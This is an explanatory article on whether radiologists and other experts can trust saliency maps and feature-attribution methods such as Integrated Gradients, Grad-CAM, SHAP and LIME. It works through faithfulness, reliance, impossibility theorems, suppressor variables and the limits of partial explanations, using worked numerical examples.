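# Can domain experts trust saliency maps and other AI explanations, and what does it take to judge one?

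## What a saliency map shows, and three ways to trust it

A saliency map is a coloured overlay on an image that marks the parts which supposedly drove an AI model's output. It is the most widely used kind of AI explanation in radiology, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026), a review for practising radiologists. A neural network turns an image into a score by a very long chain of multiplications and additions, using weights that a computer adjusted during training. People want saliency maps because they can't find a reason for the score in that arithmetic. A post hoc explanation is a second calculation, run on the finished network, that is meant to supply one.

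A radiologist is reading a chest X-ray. The software reports pneumonia and lays a warm patch of colour over the lower left lung. She might draw any of three conclusions from the patch: that the model based its finding on that area, that the lung is diseased there, or that the model is probably right and she can sign the report. A map can be good evidence for one of these conclusions and worthless for another. To judge which ones it supports, she first needs to know what the numbers behind the colours measure.

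### How the main methods get their numbers

The explanation methods in common use are feature attributions. A feature is one piece of the model's input, such as a pixel, a word or a blood value. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to one output. A saliency map is a feature attribution for pixels, with the numbers shown as colours.

A pixel's "share" of the output has no fixed meaning. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe this as an algebra problem in which an image with *d* pixels has *d* unknown shares and only one output to account for, so infinitely many answers fit. Every method adds its own rule to choose one.

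The oldest of the rules in this group uses the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a model that simply multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. In such a model the size of the weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far more tangled, but close to any one image it behaves roughly like a simple weighted sum, and the weights of that local approximation are the slopes of the score:

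$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x = x_0}$$

Here S_c is the network's score for class c (say, pneumonia), x_0 is the X-ray, and x_i is pixel i. M_i measures how sensitive the score is to a tiny change in that pixel. One backward pass through the network computes the slopes for all pixels, and for colour images the method keeps the largest of the three channel values. The vertical bars discard the sign, so the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

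A slope measures how sensitive the output is to an input, which can differ a lot from how much the input contributed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient method gives the input no credit, although nothing else could have produced the output. The method could likewise give no credit to an unmistakable opacity on an X-ray if the pneumonia score has already reached its maximum.

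Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline: a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal. For images they use a black picture. The method moves from the baseline to the real image in a straight line, takes the gradient at each point on the way, averages, and multiplies by the distance each pixel has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

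F is the model's output, x' is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the single-input case, the slope is 1 over the first half of the route and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the input gets its full credit of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. With the exact integral, the attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x'), the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, so developers can check whether they took enough steps by comparing their total with this difference.

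Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions clustered on what seemed to be lesions, with positive values around the rim of each lesion and negative values inside it. The team inferred that the network relies on the boundary, but someone else could draw a different inference from the same map.

Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, does not score pixels directly. An image network of the convolutional type contains layers of filters, and each filter produces a small grid that records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM works on the last such layer:

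1. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every grid.
2. It averages those gradients within each grid, which gives one weight per grid.
3. It adds the grids together using those weights and sets every negative total to zero.
4. It stretches the result over the original image.

The networks in the original work used a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so a whole X-ray would be reduced to 196 values, which the software then blurs into a smooth image. The third step removes everything that counted against the class, because those regions probably belong to another class. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged that the maps are coarse. Their map of a cat shows clearly where the cat is, but not why the network chose the label "tiger cat".

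SHAP adapts a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes a calculation that starts from the model's average output, as if nothing were known about the patient. It then reveals the patient's features one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. If features interact, the order matters, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. While a feature is hidden, the usual shortcut is to fill in values from other cases, assuming that the features are independent. The exact calculation grows very quickly with the number of features (20 blood values have more than a million subsets), so software normally works from a sample.

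LIME needs no access to the model's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into patches of similar pixels, make many copies with random patches greyed out, and run the model on each copy. They then fit a weighted sum that predicts the model's score from the visible patches, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. The fitted weights are the attributions. Explaining one output of a large image network took around ten minutes at the time. The choice of patches also limits what LIME can express. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", hiding patches cannot reveal the reason, because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

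These rules can disagree even when each is applied correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zeros and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because that input determines the output. SHAP, which averages over orders, gives each input half. Both sets of numbers add up to the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". A radiologist who gets two different maps for the same X-ray will be tempted to believe the one that matches her own reading. Durak and colleagues warn against this, because she would be confirming her first impression rather than checking the model.

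### A worked example

Suppose a model computes a risk score from three measurements by the formula f = 0.5a + 0.3b − 0.2c. A patient with a = b = c = 1 has a score of 0.6. The slope for *a* is 0.5 all along the route from a baseline of zeros to the patient's values, and Integrated Gradients multiplies it by the distance, which is 1. The attributions are 0.5 for *a*, 0.3 for *b* and −0.2 for *c*, which add up to 0.6.

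SHAP gives the same result if its reference value is also zero. Revealing *a*, then *b*, then *c* takes the output from 0 to 0.5, then up to 0.8, then down to 0.6. Each feature changes the output by the same amount in any order, because the features don't interact in the formula. LIME recovers the formula if it keeps all three features.

The raw gradients are also 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, but the map of Simonyan and colleagues would show the last as 0.2, and a reader could easily think that *c* had raised the risk. A display that drops negative values, as Grad-CAM does, would omit *c*, leaving the reader with 0.5 and 0.3 and no way to get 0.6.

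Now suppose we change only the baseline, and measure from an average patient with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0. For a weighted sum with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that each attribution equals the weight times the feature's distance from its average. So *a* now gets zero, while *b* keeps 0.3 and *c* keeps −0.2. These add up to 0.1, the difference between this patient's score of 0.6 and the average patient's 0.5. The earlier attributions added up to the full 0.6 because they were measured from a score of 0. A doctor who sees an empty bar beside *a* and doesn't know the baseline may well conclude that the model ignores *a*, even though *a* has the largest weight in the formula.

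This is close to the easiest case for attribution. Real networks contain many interactions, and mathematicians have proved limits on what these methods can guarantee for such networks.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

People who ask whether they can trust a saliency map are often asking more than one question. The most important distinction is between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. This distinction comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which is about language models, but its argument also applies to images. Researchers don't all use the same terms. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "correctness" for faithfulness and lists "faithfulness" and "fidelity" as other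 names for it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. So when a panel of radiologists approves a set of heat maps, it has measured only their plausibility.

A map can have either property without the other. Durak and colleagues describe models for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, that relied on the chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. A map that highlights the drain would look absurd, but it would be faithful and useful to the radiologist. A map could also highlight a plausible area of the lower lung when the score actually came from a hospital's tag in the corner of the film. Durak and colleagues consider this failure more worrying because nobody can tell such a map from a faithful one by eye. Jacovi and Goldberg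 make the same point with the example of a judge who reads an explanation of a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend. An explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model may be worse than none.

Whether the explanation helps the expert decide is a third question, and answering yes does not settle the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon find the highlighted words more convincing, follow the model more often when they see them, and make better decisions. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. The example is deliberately extreme, but any explanations that tend to look better when the model is right will improve decisions, so better decisions do not prove that an explanation is faithful.

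A faithful explanation can also be useless for the case at hand. In the worked example, the attributions for a baseline of zeros describe the arithmetic perfectly, but a doctor who has them still does not know whether the patient is ill. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to how well people decide with AI advice. They limit the claim to single decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help developers find faults in a model. That limit matters because trusting a prediction enough to act on it is different from trusting a model enough to put it into use, a distinction Ribeiro and colleagues had already made. A radiologist with a patient waiting has to judge the prediction, while the committee that chooses software for her hospital has to judge the model. A faithful map that highlights a chest drain could be decisive for the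 committee even if it never improved a single reading.

In medicine, explanations have one more property, clinical correctness, which means that their medical content is true regardless of what the model used. If a later scan confirms pneumonia under the coloured patch, the patch was clinically correct, even if the model based its score on the corner tag. Clinical correctness also differs from plausibility, since an experienced reader can be convinced by a shadow that turns out to be a fold of skin. It matters most for explanations in words, which can make outright medical claims. Durak and colleagues want these explanations judged separately on factual accuracy, clinical usefulness, grounding in the image and faithfulness.

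Each of these properties is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation simple enough to read to misrepresent a complex model somewhere, and they want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input. That standard seems right for a clinic too. A radiologist needs to know how often saliency maps misrepresent the model on chest X-rays like the one in front of her, but she doesn't need them to be faithful for every possible image.

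### Following the model and overruling it

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps by measuring reliance, which is people's behaviour when they use a model. Trust is a poor measure because it is an attitude, and people can say they trust a system but ignore it, or distrust it but follow it anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how experiments measure reliance. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong, and underreliance is overruling it when it is right.

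Accuracy alone can hide whether an expert can tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice. If a model is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a radiologist accepts everything it reports, she scores 90% but catches none of its ten errors. Agreement with the model is no better as a measure, because she may have reached the same diagnosis before she saw the model's. Many experiments therefore ask for a decision first, then show the AI's advice and allow a change of mind. Researchers can then measure two more informative rates, which are how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who started out right reject incorrect advice. If the software shows its finding from the start, researchers have no record of a first opinion and cannot compute either rate.

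A helpful explanation must make people more likely to follow the model when it is right and more likely to overrule it when it is wrong. An explanation that only makes the model more persuasive leads people to follow it more often in both cases. If the model is usually right, this may even raise average accuracy.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

A mathematical proof can show that a method cannot guarantee some property for every model of a certain kind, but not how often the method fails on the models that hospitals use. Machine tests change a particular network's input or weights and check whether the map responds as a faithful one should. They involve no people, so they cannot show that a map helps anybody. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that it is difficult to claim anything about faithfulness from such tests either, and that stability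 is perhaps the only property they measure well.

Forward simulation tests understanding by showing a person an input and its explanation and asking them to predict the model's output. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) count a prediction as correct if it matches the model's output, even where the model is wrong. Scoring against the model's output avoids having people grade explanations by eye. The test is weaker with familiar images, because anybody can guess that a good model will label a picture of a dog "dog", with or without a heat map. Baer and colleagues therefore used artificial time series, so that participants could rely only on the explanation. They also treat successful prediction as only one sign of understanding.

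Only experiments with experts on their own tasks test usefulness directly, and Doshi-Velez and Kim rank them as the strongest evidence that a system does its job. The results of these experiments hold for the task, model and experts studied, and as the invented highlighting system shows, nobody can infer faithfulness from them. Interviews and reports from deployments record what experts want from an explanation and whether they look at it, which an experiment can easily miss. Pooled reviews can show whether an effect holds across many settings, but they cannot supply what the original studies did not measure. Trials of training, warnings or new displays test whether people who cannot judge an explanation unaided can learn to, or can do so with the right information beside the map.

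## What has been proved about feature attributions

A doctor who sees a large positive attribution beside a blood value will probably assume that the patient's risk score would rise if the value rose. If she sees a zero, she will assume that the model ignores the value. Both are assumptions about how the model would score a slightly different patient. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a family of methods including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the attributions alone cannot justify either assumption.

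Two properties define the family. Completeness is the adding-up property of Integrated Gradients, with the model's average output over the baseline in place of a single baseline output:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(f,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

Here f is the model, x is the input and φ_j is the attribution of feature j. The baseline μ is usually a single reference input for Integrated Gradients, and the training data for SHAP. Linearity applies to models whose features do not interact, so that the output is a sum of one-feature functions. Each feature must then get the attribution it would have if its own function were the whole model:

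$$f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j) \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_j(f,x) = \phi(f_j, x_j)$$

Developers often cite these properties as reasons to prefer such methods to the plain gradient. But completeness is part of the problem when the question is about small changes to the input.

### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

Suppose a model f has only one feature, a blood value scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the patient's value is 1. Completeness then requires the feature's attribution to be f(1) − f(0).

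| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| f = 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |
| f = 4x(1 − x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −0.44 |

Both f = x and f = 3x − 2x² get an attribution of 1, but a small rise in the blood value raises the output of the first and lowers the output of the second. The output of a third model, f = 4x(1 − x), rises from 0 to 1 halfway between the baseline and the patient's value, then falls back to 0. This model gets an attribution of 0, although its output changes faster at the patient's value than the output of either other model.

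These attributions correctly compare the patient with the baseline, but the doctor has read them as answering a different question. Specialists make the same mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result.

### The theorem

To show that the problem doesn't depend on picking awkward curves, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the doctor's question as a hypothesis test. She has to decide whether the output rises or falls as feature j increases near the patient's value. She sees only the attributions and may apply any rule to them, including one that involves tossing a coin. Specificity is her probability of answering "rising" for a rising model, and sensitivity is her probability of answering "falling" for a falling one. Because she doesn't know which model she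 has, each figure is the lowest probability over all models of that kind.

The result rests on two assumptions. One is that the feature can vary around the patient's value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range she is asking about, as a black image normally does. The other is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either way near the patient and follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Then, for every complete and linear method and every rule,

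$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss is right half the time on both rising and falling models. If a rule is right at least 90% of the time on every falling model, it is right at most 10% of the time on some rising model. The same bound applies to any other pair of behaviours an expert might want to tell apart, such as whether the model responds to a feature or ignores it.

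The proof constructs two models that both output 1 at the patient's value, one rising between 0.9 and 1.1 and the other falling there. Outside that range, each model can follow straight lines to any output at the baseline. If both output 0 at the baseline, both get an attribution of 1, and if both output 5, both get −4. So any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the patient. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the model can be a sum of such curves.

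The theorem doesn't apply to the raw gradient. The gradient is the slope at the patient's value, so it gives the right answer in all three rows of the table, as long as the change is small enough. When a model has levelled off, its gradient is zero, which is misleading about how much an input contributed but correct about what a small change would do. Grad-CAM and LIME also fall outside the theorem, because their scores need not add up to a difference in outputs, but this doesn't prove that they work.

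### Do real models behave this badly?

A worst-case theorem is open to the objection that the networks people train might never resemble the pair of models in its proof.

Bilodeau and colleagues give a partial theoretical answer for a very simple family of models, f = axⁿ − x. They drew *a* at random from a bell curve and compared the sign of the attribution with the sign of the slope. Under their conditions on the baseline, the signs disagree for between a quarter and a half of the models.

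They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of them tables (wine, credit, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone) and three of them collections of small images (digits, clothing and everyday objects). They trained ten networks on each, took 20 test cases, and moved one feature at a time up or down by as much as 10% of its range while holding the rest fixed. From the changes in output, they measured whether raising the feature raises the output on average and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. Then they checked how well the attributions predicted those results.

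SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every comparison. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing. The choice of baseline also changed how well Integrated Gradients did, and a user without strong knowledge of the model can't tell in advance which baseline suits the question.

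The image result is limited evidence against saliency maps because each question concerned a single pixel, whereas a radiologist looks at a patch. A method could fail on individual pixels and still mark roughly the right region. The networks were also small, and none of the images was medical. But nobody designed these networks to defeat attribution, so the failures are not limited to contrived models.

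### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose to remedy this by running the model again on altered inputs. If a hospital worries that its pneumonia model responds to the tag in the corner of an X-ray, a developer can change the tag's pixels at random many times, run the model on each altered image, and see whether the score changes.

They also calculate what this costs. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, and the developer varies p features together over a range of size δ, looking for an effect of at least ε. After n runs, the probability of finding such an effect is at least

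$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{p}\right)^{n}$$

If a model ignores the tag, its output never changes, so the test never wrongly reports that the model uses it. With L = 1, changes of 5% and an effect of 1%, the test needs roughly 20,000 runs to have about a 90% chance of success for ten pixels. By the same formula, it needs five runs for one pixel and about 200 million for twenty. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no other way of choosing the test images could do much better in the worst case.

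A real tag covers far more than twenty pixels, so nobody can rule out every possible dependence on it this way. It takes much less computation to paint over the tag and run the model once more to see whether this patient's score changes. If it does, the score depends on the tag. If it doesn't, the score may still depend on the tag, because some other change to it might have an effect. The check requires access to the model, which a radiologist looking at a finished overlay usually won't have.

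### How simple the model has to be

For a linear model, all the common methods give the right answer about small changes, which is why the earlier example with three measurements caused so little trouble. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out how far beyond linear models this holds for tables of data, rather than images.

They start with a reader who knows what type of model she has and has seen its output for one patient. Many models of that type would have produced the same output. An explanation is informative if it lets her rule out at least one way the model might have scored other patients. This is a weak requirement, which they call necessary but "by no means sufficient" for a useful explanation.

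A gradient explanation rules out nothing about the model's predictions for any finite list of other patients if the reader knows only that the model is smooth, even if she also knows a limit on its steepness. Someone could alter a candidate model in a tiny region around this patient until its slope matched the explanation, without changing its predictions for the others. This stops working if there is a limit on how fast the slope can change, because a new slope at one point then affects the surrounding region too. The gradient is accurate for a small enough change in the patient's data, but without such a limit the reader doesn't know how small that change must be.

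SHAP is likewise informative for decision trees only if their depth has a known limit. Counterfactual explanations, which show a similar case that the model classifies differently, are informative if that case is provably the nearest one. In practice, software finds a close case without a guarantee that it is the nearest.

Günther and colleagues prove that, for the unrestricted model classes, any finite number of gradients or SHAP explanations is as uninformative as a single one. This should worry anyone who averages SHAP values over many patients to learn how a model works in general.

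These results, however, cover only conclusions that are certain, meaning that they hold for every model that fits the explanation. Günther and colleagues leave open whether a reader could draw probable conclusions, which matters because most clinical decisions rest on them. They do not think their results make such explanations wrong or useless, since the explanations can serve as rough guides for exploring data or finding bugs. They object to high-risk uses, in which people expect to rely on what an explanation implies. For those uses, they want the explanation to come with further information, such as a limit on how quickly the model's output can change, which none of the methods described so far supplies.

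### Features that help the model but say nothing about the disease

A simple model still doesn't make every inference from its attributions safe. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a model that does nothing but subtract one measurement from another. Let z be 1 for an ill patient and −1 for a healthy one, and let η be a disturbance that has nothing to do with the illness. The measurements are

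$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

and the model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers z perfectly.

Suppose η is 5. An ill patient has measurements of 6 and 5, and a healthy patient has 4 and 5. From a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives the ill patient attributions of 6 and −5, and the healthy patient 4 and −5. The second measurement gets −5 for both patients, even though it can't tell them apart by itself. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the answer, but it improves the prediction by removing noise from an informative feature.

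Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model corrects for the patient's age, and age gets an attribution. A doctor might wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor for the disease or, if she already knows that it isn't, that the model is faulty. In images, lighting or an object that partly covers the target could play the same role as age.

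Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a noisier version of the subtraction example. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and the gradient all assign the suppressor some importance whenever the noise in the two measurements is correlated. Looking only at the highest-ranked features doesn't avoid the problem, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. Deleting the suppressor makes the model less accurate, so a common automated test of faithfulness would also count it as important.

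It is debatable whether the explanation has failed here. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes importance as influence on the model from importance as a statistical relation to the thing predicted. The attributions in the example are accurate in the first sense, since the model does subtract the second measurement. The mistake is to infer that a feature is a sign of the disease because the model used it. A radiologist makes the reverse inference when she checks a heat map against the anatomy and distrusts the model because the map highlights the wrong place, so even a perfectly faithful map could lead her to reject a good model.

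Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero, because they use the data as well as the model. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by how strongly it varies with the model's output. In the subtraction example, the output is z, which is unrelated to η, so the second measurement scores zero. Haufe and colleagues report that newer versions extend the idea to non-linear models and have done better in benchmarks. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) starts from the same two-measurement example.

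Wilming and colleagues' formulas cover a linear model with two features. The researchers don't expect real suppressors to be completely unrelated to the target. It is still an open question how often a radiologist would encounter a suppressor that mattered.

### Rankings that put the wrong feature first

Doctors may pay less attention to the exact attributions than to which feature ranks highest. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show that the highest-ranked feature can be irrelevant to the prediction. They consider sets of features whose values are enough to fix the output, whatever values the other features take, and remove from each set any feature it doesn't need. A feature is irrelevant to the prediction if it appears in none of the resulting sets.

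One of their examples has four yes-or-no features. In medical terms, suppose a model raises an alarm if finding 4 is present and exactly two of findings 1, 2 and 3 are present. A patient has all four findings, so there is no alarm. Having findings 1, 2 and 3 together rules out an alarm whether or not finding 4 is present. Removing any one of those three would set off the alarm, but removing finding 4 would change nothing. Yet finding 4 has a Shapley value of 0.17, larger in magnitude than the −0.12 for each of the other three. These are the exact values that SHAP estimates.

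Shapley values average over cases in which some of the other findings are unknown. If nothing else is known, the presence of finding 4 doubles the chance of an alarm, from 3/16 to 3/8. This general effect therefore counts toward the score, even though finding 4 makes no difference for this patient.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that for any number of features from four upwards, there are models in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. Their lower bound on the number of such models, which they call "fairly loose", guarantees only one among the 65,536 possible with four yes-or-no features. A hospital therefore can't use it to judge how common the problem is. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) plots cases of the same kind from several datasets. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang single out medical diagnosis as a field where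 misleading rankings could do harm.

The main reply to the counterexamples accepts them and tries to repair SHAP. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the fault to the characteristic function, the rule that assigns a worth to each partial set of known features. Standard SHAP uses the model's average output. Other rules avoid the reported problems, though they are at least as hard to compute, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses one of them to define new scores. If this is right, SHAP can keep Shapley's method of dividing a total among the features but needs a different total to divide.

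*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when equally accurate models can rely on different correlated features, no ranking formula can put every pair of features in order and be both faithful to each model and stable across them. A computer has checked the proof in the proof language Lean. Suppose, for example, that two blood tests rise and fall together. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first test, and the next run an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the second. A ranking that puts one test above the other must either change between the models or misdescribe one of them. For a hospital, this means that a routine software update could change the order of the features in a patient's explanation even though the patient's data and diagnosis are unchanged.

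### Questions that do have answers

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) helps interpret all these results by treating an attribution as a summary of a model, much as an average is a summary of a set of measurements. An average is useful to people who know what it measures, and it isn't false just because two very different datasets can share it. The paper therefore argues that researchers should state which question each explanation method is meant to answer.

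People who use the same model often have different questions. Haufe and colleagues compare a regulator who wants to know whether race unduly affects a model's decisions, a physician who wants to be sure that a clinical model doesn't depend on biologically irrelevant features, and a developer who wants to drop unused inputs. An attribution may help the developer, but the regulator and the physician also need to know how the features relate to each other and to the outcome in the data. A large attribution for race could mean that the model exploits race, or that it is removing the effect of race from another feature.

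Haufe and colleagues want researchers to begin with what the user needs to know, turn it into a precise problem, and only then design a method and test it on data where the right answer is known. A radiologist might ask whether the pneumonia score would drop below the alarm threshold if the opacity in the lower left lung were replaced by normal lung. Unlike "Why did the model predict pneumonia?", this question specifies both the change and the result that would count, so a developer could test it by editing the image and running the model again.

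## Why a partial explanation is hard to judge

A heat map seldom comes with a precise question it is meant to answer. It marks a region, and the radiologist has to work out why that region mattered to the model. The map is a partial explanation, meaning that it shows only some of the features the model used, or shows where they are but not how the model used them. Even a perfectly faithful map can be partial, so a more accurate attribution method would not remove the difficulty of judging it.

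### What a highlight leaves out

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) prints two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog. The first shows the network's evidence that the picture contains a Siberian husky, and the second its evidence that the picture contains a transverse flute. The two maps look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably take it as a good reason to believe the label because it covers the dog, but the flute map covers the dog just as well.

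Both maps may be accurate, since a network can draw on the same pixels for every class it scores. It uses those pixels differently for each class, but neither map shows how. Rudin objects to demonstrating a method only on the correct label, because readers then never see the flute map. Saliency maps tend to highlight edges, so several classes often get similar maps, and the maps could look just as convincing if the model were always wrong. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also says that the maps highlight the pixels behind a prediction, "but they do not explain how the pixels are used".

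On a chest X-ray, a highlighted patch over the lower left lung could mean that the model responded to a cloudy texture, to the blurred edge of the heart or to a cable lying across the chest. If the software doesn't show whether an attribution is positive or negative, the patch may have counted against pneumonia. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, illustrates this with invented highlights for a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative. If a word has the same colour in the maps for both labels, readers can't tell which label it supports. Harbecke proposes that a feature's attributions should add up to zero across the classes, because the class probabilities add up to one and whatever a word adds to one class it must take from the others.

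A saliency map also does not show the baseline image used for comparison. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) describe in *Explaining Explanations in AI* how this can mislead people. If the baseline is plain grey, grey pixels seem to have no effect. If it is a blurred copy of the image, only fine texture seems to matter, and the model appears to ignore colour.

The other unstated comparison is between labels. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why husky?" from the contrastive question "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and both from the broader "Why dog?" Highlighted fur could be a good explanation of why the model chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but irrelevant to why it chose "dog" over "cat". A user who doesn't know which question the map answers can easily misread it.

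Suppose a shadow on an X-ray adds 2 points to a model's pneumonia score and 2 points to its heart-failure score, while a fainter sign nearby adds 1 point to pneumonia and nothing to heart failure. A map that answers "Why pneumonia?" will be brightest on the shadow. A map that answers "Why pneumonia and not heart failure?" will give the shadow 2 − 2 = 0 and the fainter sign 1 − 0 = 1. Software can compute the second map with Integrated Gradients or SHAP by subtracting one class's attributions from the other's. Most software shows the first map, even though a radiologist hesitating between the two diagnoses needs the second.

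The absence of something is even harder to highlight. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, considers people who judge whether online comments are personal attacks. They can highlight the insult in an attack, but they can't highlight the reason a comment is harmless, which is that it contains no insult. Similarly, a model may report "no pneumonia" on a chest X-ray because no part of either lung looks cloudy, and a saliency map that highlights a few patches can't show that.

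### The same map for opposite rules

A highlight also doesn't show how the model combines the features. Suppose a model checks an X-ray for two findings, one in each lung, and outputs 1 for an alarm or 0 for none. One version raises the alarm only if both findings are present (AND), while another raises it if either is present (OR). The patient in this example has both findings, and the baseline is an X-ray with neither.

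| | AND: both needed | OR: either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither finding | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one finding | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both findings | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of each finding | 1/2 | 1/2 |

SHAP reveals the findings one at a time. Under AND, the first finding changes nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Under OR, the first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second changes nothing. Each finding comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a score of 1/2 under either rule.

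Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers. We can write AND as x₁x₂ and OR as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, and move both inputs together from 0 to 1. At a point α along the way, the slope for x₁ is α under AND and 1 − α under OR, and both average 1/2:

$$\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the radiologist recognises one of the highlighted findings as a fold of skin, the alarm still stands under OR, because the other finding is enough by itself, but it should be withdrawn under AND. The heat map is the same under both rules, so her expertise in reading X-rays doesn't help her unless she also knows which rule applies.

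The impossibility theorems concerned what would happen if a feature changed slightly. The loss here is simpler, because it takes four outputs to describe the model's behaviour on two findings, and the map reduces them to two numbers. One more number, the interaction f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), would distinguish the rules, since it is +1 under AND and −1 under OR. But an image with 10,000 pixels would need nearly 50 million of these numbers, one for each pair of pixels, and larger groups can interact too.

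### Is the highlighted part enough?

Two measures describe what a highlighted set of features S does by itself and what happens without it:

$$\text{sufficiency}(S) = f(x) - f(x_S), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness}(S) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})$$

Here x_S keeps the features in S and sets the rest to the baseline, while x_{∖S} does the opposite. Sufficiency near zero is good because it means the highlighted part alone reproduces the output. High comprehensiveness means the output drops sharply without the highlighted part.

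If S contains only the first finding, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both 1 under AND, because that finding does not trigger the alarm alone and removing it stops the alarm. Under OR both are 0, because the finding triggers the alarm alone and removing it changes nothing. The measures therefore distinguish the two rules when the highlight covers one finding, but when it covers both, sufficiency is 0 and comprehensiveness is 1 under either rule. So a highlight can get the best possible score on both measures without showing how the model combines the findings.

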